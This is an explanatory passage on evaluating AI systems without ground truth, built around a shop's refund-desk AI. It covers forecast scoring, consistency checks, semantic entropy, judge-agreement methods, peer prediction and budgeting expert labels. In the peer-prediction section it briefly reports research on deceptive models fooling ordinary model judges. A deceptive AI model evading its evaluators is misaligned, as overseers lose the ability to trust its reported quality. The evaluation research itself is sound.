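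Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data from 1,891 bail cases in Wisconsin. A judge saw a computed risk score in a random half of the cases. Seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Decisions based on the score alone would probably have been worse, mainly because they would have required bail from people who would have caused no trouble. However, the method gives only a range for how well those decisions would have done.

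The result differs from the large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, but the two are hard to compare. The Wisconsin score is a fixed formula based on nine factors covering age and criminal history, while Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm from the data. The comparison between judge and score also depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the score only if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

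## What can be measured when there is no ground truth?

Ground truth can be missing for three reasons. Sometimes it isn't available yet. If the refund desk's AI says that a denied customer has a 30% chance of starting a chargeback, the bank's records will show within a few months whether the customer did. Sometimes it exists but is too difficult to establish, such as whether a mug was already broken when the customer opened the parcel. And sometimes there is no single correct answer, as with how warmly to apologise to an angry customer, where careful raters can legitimately disagree.

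If the truth will be known later, the evaluator can record the AI's answer and check it then. Otherwise, the evaluator can only compare the answer with the AI's other answers and with the verdicts of other graders.

### Forecasts that events will settle

To score a forecast, the shop has to store the stated probability before the event, along with the exact question, the deadline and the rule for what counts as "yes". Once the deadline passes, it can compute the Brier score. If the true chance of a chargeback is q and the AI states p, the expected score is

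q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If an AI gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p = q, so an AI cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second term, q(1 − q), comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. It is 0.21 for an event with a 30% chance and about 0.05 for one with a 5% chance, so Brier scores are comparable only between systems that answered the same questions.

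Scoring predictions before all the cases have settled distorts the result. Suppose the AI gives each of 1,000 denied customers a 10% chance of starting a chargeback within 90 days, and 100 of them do. After 30 days, 40 have started one and the other 960 cases are still open. If the shop scored only the settled cases, it would find 40 chargebacks out of 40 and wrongly conclude that 10% was far too low.

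Testing on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but the model may have seen them in its training data. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 only on questions published after the model's training data ended, and limited its news searches to articles older than each question.

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. If the shop pays every customer the AI rates as likely to start a chargeback, those chargebacks never happen and the forecasts look wrong. To score them fairly, the shop needs a random group of customers whose treatment doesn't depend on the forecast.

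Once the outcomes of forecasts are known, evaluators can measure how a model errs as well as how often. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model was overconfident about which scientific advances would prove feasible, with expected calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.31. GPT-5.4 leaned towards "yes" and most of the others towards "no". All of them overestimated how long the advances would take.

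### Consistency tests

Two contradictory forecasts for 2035 cannot both be right, even though nobody can score either one yet. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such contradictions to test models whose answers people cannot check. The evaluator needs a rule for how the correct answers must be related when the inputs are related in a particular way. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

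The refund desk could use rules like these:

| Relation | Test | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewording** | Send the same complaint in different words | The category changes |
| **Negation** | Ask how likely it is that the shop owes a refund, then how likely it is that it doesn't | The answers don't add up to 100% |
| **Logical link** | Ask for the chance of a chargeback within 30 days and within 90 days | The 30-day figure is higher |
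| **Known effect of a change** | Move a request from day 13 to day 3 of the return window | The AI approves on day 13 but denies on day 3 |

The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. Its main attraction is that it saves work, since someone writes a rule once and a program can then apply it to millions of inputs without any labels.

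Fluri and colleagues found contradictions even in Leela, a chess engine far better than any human. They rotated or mirrored 200,000 chess positions without pawns, which should not change a position's value. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of them. A search for bad cases found up to nine times as many large errors as random sampling. Language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but they were off by more than 20 points in 11% of cases. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

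A violation can also show the minimum size of an error. If a model gives a 60% probability to an event happening and 60% to it not happening, at least one of those figures is wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the true probability is.

This works only if the rule holds for the inputs being tested. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran 561,267 tests on three older models, using 36 rules from earlier research. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation, but of the 937 violations the researchers read, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms occurred because it is hard to change a text automatically without changing the right answer. Replacing a word with a near-synonym, for instance, can alter what a sentence implies.

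Suppose the refund desk sends 1,000 messages to its AI in two wordings each, and the category changes for 80 of them. If 60% of those changes are real faults, at least 48 of the 2,000 answers are wrong, or 2.4%. The test can't set an upper limit, because an AI can give the same wrong answer to both wordings. An AI that put every message in "damaged item" would never change its answer, and one that had learned the wrong return window would apply it to both wordings.

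### Does consistency go with accuracy?

Consistency can still be a useful hint about accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten consistency rules. It measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Forecasters with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 for all ten rules combined.

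The rules differed a good deal in how closely violations tracked forecasting accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. One of the best requires the chance of P, multiplied by the chance of Q given P, to equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 with the Brier score. For the negation rule, the correlation ranged from 0.67 on one set of questions to −0.36 on another. One reason may be that negation is easy to satisfy. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes it but fails the rule for P and Q, because 50% times 50% is 25%. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate anyway.

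The correlation between consistency and accuracy may disappear once somebody optimises for consistency. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency rules, the forecasts did better on those rules, but neither their performance on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. Yuan and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.1. They trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together, which reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But a language model without that training removed all the contradictions and made the Brier score 4.0% worse. A model can reconcile two forecasts by moving either one towards the other, and consistency alone doesn't show which is more accurate.

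### Semantic entropy

An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and see whether the meaning of the answer changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this to find "confabulations", wrong answers that vary at random from one attempt to the next. A program samples about ten answers and groups those that imply each other, so that "two weeks" and "14 days" count as one meaning. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

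semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Suppose the refund desk asks its AI ten times how long customers have to return an item. If six answers mean 14 days, three mean 30 and one means 28, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean the same thing, the entropy is zero.

Semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty in the meaning of a model's answers, had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers across 30 combinations of tasks and older models. Measuring uncertainty in the wording instead gave 0.69. For longer texts, the method splits the text into separate claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checks whether new answers agree with the claim.

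The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI wrongly answers "30 days" in all ten attempts, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error in four small models. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that did not. That contrast is close to true by definition, since they had selected the second group for its lack of variation. More informatively, they found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. The method may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

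*Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some data sets, nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that models had answered with false content and counted how often all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.62 on all seven tests, so it was not much better than guessing.

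Some of that failure probably comes from the grouping. Two long summaries that differ in a single figure are so similar that a program may put them in the same group. When Pawar and colleagues measured how similar the answers were instead of sorting them into groups, the AUC on financial summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.75. Signals from the probabilities the model gave to its own words also helped on most tests. But the tests had only 30 to 200 questions each, and no method was best in every case.

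Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. High entropy is better evidence of a problem, but only for questions with one correct answer. If the shop asks for a friendly way to close a letter, ten different answers may all be fine.

### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Several graders can provide information that one grader's repeated answers cannot. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the Dawid–Skene method of estimating raters' reliability. The method was designed for patient records, but it works for any set of graders who judge the same items.

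A simple case shows why it needs no correct answers. Suppose judges A, B and C each give a pass or fail to the same replies, half of which are good. Each judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b,

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

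The quantity 2a − 1 is the judge's Youden's J. Each pair's agreement therefore gives the product of two Js, and three pairs are enough to find all three. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of replies, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

J of A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

and A's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The shop has learned how accurate all three judges are without labelling a single reply.

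The figures would look the same if the judges were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because judges who are nearly always wrong also agree with each other. The evaluator has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows any share of good replies and a separate sensitivity and specificity for each judge. It starts with a guess at the right verdicts, such as the majority vote, and calculates each judge's error rates as if the guess were correct. It then uses those error rates to estimate the probability that each reply is good, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints, such as a rule that an item cannot belong to two exclusive categories. On four data sets, its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies.

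The method also assumes that each item has one true category. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this assumption doesn't fit when quality varies continuously, as politeness does. But the independence assumption causes the most trouble with language models.

### When judges share their mistakes

Judge A is wrong on 100 of every 1,000 replies and B on 200. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20. Now suppose that A and B learned from similar data and are both wrong on 80. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they now agree on 86% of replies instead of 74%. Their agreement with C doesn't change. The same calculation then gives

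J of A = √(0.72 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.98

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 66% |

A now seems almost perfect, and C looks worse because it doesn't share the others' mistakes. This can't be detected from the three agreement figures, because three judges with independent errors and accuracies of 99%, 87% and 66% would produce exactly the same figures. Human labels on 200 random replies would expose the problem, since a measured accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of only about four points.

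Adding judges can reveal some shared errors. Four judges give six pairwise agreement rates but have only four accuracies to estimate, so when judges share errors, there may be no set of accuracies that fits all six rates. But if all the judges reward long replies, the method can treat length as the hidden truth and still fit the agreement rates very well.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that errors are nearly independent when advisers have not communicated, or when algorithms use different designs or sources of information. Language models fit that description poorly, because they train on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's output.

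*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far nine model judges were from independence on about 1,000 items with known labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 labels may be wrong, but in about half of these cases the judges reported a contradiction where the label had none, which looks like a shared tendency.

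Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Their questions had free-form answers, which give two models many more ways to be wrong than the short list of labels that judges choose from. Llama was also much larger than Qwen. Asking a model from another family to check a fact in a draft may therefore be more useful than the nine-judge result suggests.

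Models also tend to fail together because some questions are hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues tried to remove this effect in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (April 2026), which compared 18 models from six families on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair, they estimated how often both models would fail a question of a given difficulty if their errors were independent, then counted the joint failures above that estimate, giving more weight to easy questions. They also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option, after adjusting for how popular it was among the other models. Both measures showed dependence within and across families, including among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

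Three of the models then judged answers to a different set of questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the less trustworthy its approval of that model's answers tended to be. The correlation was about 0.5, and about 0.45 on a separate mathematics test. Three judges are a small sample, and the audit doesn't show what causes the dependence.

Correcting for shared errors has brought little benefit so far. When Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges with overlapping errors, a panel's accuracy rose from 84.7% under majority vote to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%. Both methods also required questions with known answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) tries to estimate the dependence between judges from unlabelled verdicts, but it has to assume a particular form for that dependence.

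### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a grader's report by how well it predicts what another grader will report about the same item. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 as a way to reward honest reviews when nobody can check them.

Suppose half of the replies in a set are good, and judges A and B, whose errors are independent, agree on 74% of the set. When A reports "good", a program predicts a 74% chance that B will also say "good". When A reports "bad", it predicts 26%. A receives the Brier score of that prediction, where lower is better. A's expected score is 0.19 (0.74 × 0.26) if it reports its actual judgment, 0.31 if it tosses a coin, and 0.42 if it reports the opposite, so A does best by reporting its actual judgment.

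The guarantee holds only if B is also honest and the program has a correct model of how the two judges' reports are related. If B passes everything, A does best by passing everything too. Later versions reduce this problem by scoring judges on their rate of agreement on the same reply minus their rate of agreement on different replies. Two judges who pass everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn 0, while honest judges earn 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

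This version also fails when judges share errors. If half the replies are long and both judges pass exactly those, they agree on every reply and on half of all mismatched pairs. Their score is 0.50, twice that of the honest judges. This flaw matters most when an evaluator uses the score to train or select models.

Language models have made it possible to apply peer prediction to free text. In 2024 Shengwei Xu and colleagues scored reviews of scientific papers by measuring how much more probable a language model found a second review after reading the first. They found these scores harder to inflate by rewording or lengthening a review than those of a GPT-4o judge. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues reported in 2026 that ordinary model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. These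 results are promising for cases where the evaluated model is stronger than any available judge. The method still needs graders whose errors differ, because a misconception that every grader holds also makes their reports easy to predict.

Peer prediction doesn't require a single correct answer, so the refund desk could use it to evaluate the tone of its replies. A rater whose comments help predict other raters' comments is responding to something in the reply that others notice too. The shop would still have to choose raters who react like its customers.

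## How does an evaluator combine these methods on a limited budget?

Guides from several organisations mostly recommend the same approach to choosing evaluation methods. The evaluator decides what the result is for, has programs check whatever they can, uses a model judge for the rest, and has people check the judge. The guides give less help with deciding where to spend a few dozen hours of expert time. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the NAAIMES guidance, it is still an open question what evaluators with few resources should do first.

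### What the guides recommend

In an example from Anthropic's guide to testing agents, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Programs check that the ticket is closed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the refund went through and was no more than $100. A model judge grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The role of human graders is mainly to calibrate the model judges.

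*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* bases the choice of method on the structure of the output. Data in a fixed format gets a schema check, answers drawn from documents get citation tests, and open prose gets a rubric or a judge. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, says the measure should also reflect what the organisation values, such as catching every fraud or never accusing an honest customer.

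*EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) describes an interactive guide developed at NHS England. The user enters a task with its risks and requirements, and the guide suggests methods. It then lists any risks the chosen methods don't fully cover. The refund desk could do this on paper, and might find that nothing in its plan would catch a reply that promises a voucher the policy doesn't allow.

The US standards institute NIST suggests in its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated tests may suit organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they can't meet every objective. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a second NIST draft, sets out four stages for building a test around an organisation's own goals. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) welcomes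 that flexibility but expects companies to feel pressure to turn the framework into a checklist.

The guides disagree about how much grading people should do. Anthropic's shorter guide advises developers to avoid human grading if possible, and to use many automatically graded questions rather than a few graded by hand. IMDA wants model judges to supplement expert judgement, not replace it, especially when the stakes are high. The shorter guide's advice makes sense for a developer who tries ten prompts a day and only needs to drop the bad ones, but it is poor advice for estimating how many replies are wrong, because scoring more replies doesn't remove a judge's bias.

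For a first test, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes to a system tend to have large effects. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A set of past failures can show whether old faults have returned, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate because it isn't a random sample.

### Does following a guide improve decisions?

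Anthropic bases its guide on its own work and its customers', while IMDA drew on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications, and on comments from more than 60. This evidence suggests that the advice is practical, but not that it leads to better decisions. Neither guide is backed by a direct test, which would mean giving a guide to some teams and not to others, then comparing the systems they launch.

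Dejl and Pearson tested scoring methods but did not study the people who use their guide. They used the task of turning 120 conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. They had a model rewrite notes with the same meaning, with small changes of content, and with large changes. A good method should give lower scores as the changes get larger. The best model judge followed that order almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.999, while ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, had a correlation of 0.049. The choice of method also affected how models ranked. Of six models, Llama 3.1 8B scored best on one version of ROUGE and worst with the best judge.

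These were deliberate changes, so the judge may do worse on subtle errors. But the test needs no human labels, which makes it a good first step on a small budget. The refund desk could take 50 good replies, change "14 days" to "30 days" in each, and reject any judge that doesn't detect the error.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also reports an experiment on what happens when a team watches only one score. It tried five prompts on two small models from 2024, with 30 cases per task. These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

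| Prompt | Extracting data in a strict format | Answering from sources with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4/30 | 26/30 |
| Generic rules added to the user's prompt | 22/30 | 9/30 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30/30 | 16/30 |
| Guidance written not to conflict with the task | 25/30 | 21/30 |

A team that checked only extraction would have adopted the full "improved" prompt without knowing that it lowered the citation score from 26 to 16. The effect also depended on the model, as the generic rules that lowered Qwen's citation score raised Llama 3 8B's from 19 to 22.

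In this small experiment, one person wrote the prompts and the tests, each case ran once, and the citation test checked for citation marks and expected words without checking every claim. The experiment is weak evidence of how current models would respond, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance. If one prompt produces the refund desk's categories, replies and decisions, the shop should rerun the tests for all three after any change, even one meant only to make replies warmer.

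### Arguing that a score is valid

Before paying for labels, the evaluator should be able to say what the score will be used for and why it is suitable. The argument has four parts:

| Part | Example from the refund desk |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Whether to send "parcel not delivered" replies without an employee reading them |
| **Property claimed** | The share of these replies that state the policy correctly and answer the question |
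| **Evidence linking score and property** | The replies are a random sample of recent ones, and the expert who labelled them saw the policy and the carrier's record |
| **What would refute the claim** | Replies with a planted policy error score as well as the originals, or customers complain as often about replies that passed as about those that failed |

The evaluator should write down the last part before seeing any scores, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

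Research benchmarks often lack parts of this argument. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 conference papers and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that remained. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with evidence of validity, 32.4% with a comparison to human performance, and 16.0% with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covers only academic papers, so company tests may be better or worse.

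In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the test items came from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues explain the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, show how evidence can count against a validity claim. Tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order, and should agree more than tests of different things do. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check this.

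One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests, probably because a model can answer "John" through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice. By contrast, the rankings from OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, were much closer to those of other tests of excessive refusal than to those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests.

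The format of a test also affected the rankings. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (0.275 against 0.138 in a joint regression). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a model judge and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

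Low agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, since "safety" may cover several unrelated behaviours. The analysis also doesn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make unrelated tests rank models alike. The analysis is still a useful check for the refund desk. Suppose a judge and an expert both rate 100 replies for tone and accuracy. If the judge's tone ratings correlate at 0.7 with its own accuracy ratings but only 0.3 with the expert's tone ratings, the judge's tone ratings probably reflect a general impression of the reply, and the shop should not report them as a measure of tone.

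### The methods side by side

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough costs per 1,000 items of $0.01 for exact matching, $10 to $50 for a model judge and at least $1,000 for human evaluators. The costs below use those figures where they apply and exclude setup.

| Method | Evidence needed | Cost per item | Typical error | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact match** | A correct label | Almost nothing | Repeats mistakes in the labels | Good models agree with each other but not with the label |
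| **Answer matching** | A reference answer | A few cents at most | Rejects correct answers missing from the reference | People accept many of the rejected answers |
| **Program check** | A rule or a record | Almost nothing | Passes faults that the rule doesn't cover | The pass rate rises but a sample read by a person is no better |
| **Human label** | An expert with the policy and case file | $1 or more | Raters share a misunderstanding or apply different standards | A second reader often disagrees |
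| **Model judge alone** | A clear criterion and the same case file | 1 to 5 cents | Systematic bias | Verdicts change when two answers swap places |
| **Model judge with a labelled subset** | Human labels on a random sample | The judge's cost, plus the labels | Old labels no longer fit | The judge's error rates differ on fresh labels |
| **Edits and approvals** | Logs of employees' actions | Almost nothing | Measures the reviewer as well as the AI | Employees miss planted errors |
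| **Random audit of denials** | An investigation of each sampled case | Expert time, and sometimes postage | Leaves out customers who don't reply | The response rate drops |
| **Consistency test** | A rule that links two answers | One extra answer from the AI | Misses errors that the AI repeats | Contradictions fall but accuracy on labelled cases doesn't rise |

### Spending 800 labels

Suppose the refund desk has 40 hours of an expert's time. At three minutes a label, that is 800 labels.

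Before collecting expert labels, the shop should run its program checks on all 10,000 cases, reject any judge that misses planted errors, and read a few dozen failures to see whether the tests are fair. Otherwise it may waste the labels on a faulty test. Anthropic describes a research test on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after fixes to the test and a less restrictive set-up.

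The shop could then divide the labels like this:

| Output | Labels with chargeback data | 95% margin | Labels without it | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Category** | 150 | ±4.8 points | 100 | ±5.9 points |
| **Reply** | 400 | ±3.5 points | 300 | ±4.1 points |
| **Decision** | 250 | ±3.5 points | 400 | ±3.5 points |

The category gets the fewest expert labels because other evidence is easy to get. An ordinary employee can label a message in about thirty seconds, and staff who open a misrouted message usually move it, which leaves a record. If about 90% of messages are categorized correctly, 150 expert labels are enough to detect a serious fault, though not to measure accuracy for each of the eight categories.

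The reply gets the most because every customer receives one and no record shows whether it answered the question. The shop also uses the expert's labels to correct the judge's score on the thousands of unlabeled replies. It uses 60 of the 400 labels to improve the judge's instructions and keeps 340 for the final estimate. NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point, but says the absolute number matters more than the percentage. Assuming the same judge as before and 80% good replies, keeping only 100 labels for the final estimate would widen the margin to 6.4 points.

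The expert uses all 250 decision labels on denials, because returned items already show which approvals were wrong. Suppose 200 of the month's 2,000 denials led to a chargeback, and the banks sided with the customer in 120. The expert reviews 230 of the other 1,800 files without seeing the AI's recommendation and finds that 23 denials, or 10%, were wrong. That implies about 180 wrong denials among the 1,800. Adding the 120 from chargebacks gives about 300, or 15% of all denials. The expert uses the last 20 labels to check whether the banks' rulings fit the shop's policy. The sample has to come from a month old enough for the banks to have ruled, and some files will need more evidence from the customer.

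Denials are a fifth of the cases but get almost a third of the labels because each mistake is expensive. A margin of 3.5 points leaves the number of wrongly denied customers uncertain by 70 a month, or $8,400 at $120 per wrong denial.

If the shop loses the chargeback data, the expert has to sample from all 2,000 denials, and with 250 labels the margin of error would grow to 4.4 points. Bringing it back to 3.5 requires 400 labels, so the shop moves 150 labels to the denials, 100 from the replies and 50 from the categories. The estimates for replies and categories become less precise, but the judge still helps with the replies and staff still correct the categories.

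However, more labels can't replace the bank's independence. If the expert and the AI misread the policy in the same way, the labels will mark the AI's mistakes as correct. So the shop should ask someone outside the refund desk to judge a few dozen of the 400 denials.

Some questions need far fewer labels. If a review costs $4 and is reliable, as assumed for the approval thresholds, reviewing every denial saves money when more than 3.3% of denials are wrong. Suppose 8 of the first 50 randomly chosen denials prove wrong. The confidence interval for the error rate runs from 8% to 29%, entirely above 3.3%, so the shop can start reviewing every denial after those 50 labels. The rest of the sample helps estimate how much the shop owes customers it wrongly refused, which is a harder question.

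### When to check again

NIST (2026) considers monitoring after launch necessary but says validated methods for it are still at an early stage, so there is no proven schedule. The shop should run its checks when something happens that could make the old labels misleading.

Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change to an agent and every model upgrade. For a new model, the refund desk should also have experts label some of its replies. NAAIMES warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, so the shop should also rerun its tests whenever it changes providers.

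Overall accuracy can change with the mix of cases, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the AI sorts 80% of "parcel not delivered" messages correctly and 92% of all others. If undelivered-parcel messages rise from 20% to 50% of the total before Christmas, overall accuracy falls from 89.6% to 86%. The shop can calculate this from its old labels by weighting each category's accuracy by its new share of messages. But with only about 30 labels for undelivered parcels, the 80% estimate has a margin of error of 14 points, so that category needs more labels before the rush. A new product or policy always needs new labels, because the old ones don't cover it.

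**New reviewers.** A new expert or panel should first relabel some of the replies that the old one labeled. Suppose the old expert passed 40 of 50 replies, and the new one fails six of those 40 but agrees on the other 44. If both had the same standard, all six disagreements would go the same way only about 3% of the time, so the new expert is probably stricter.
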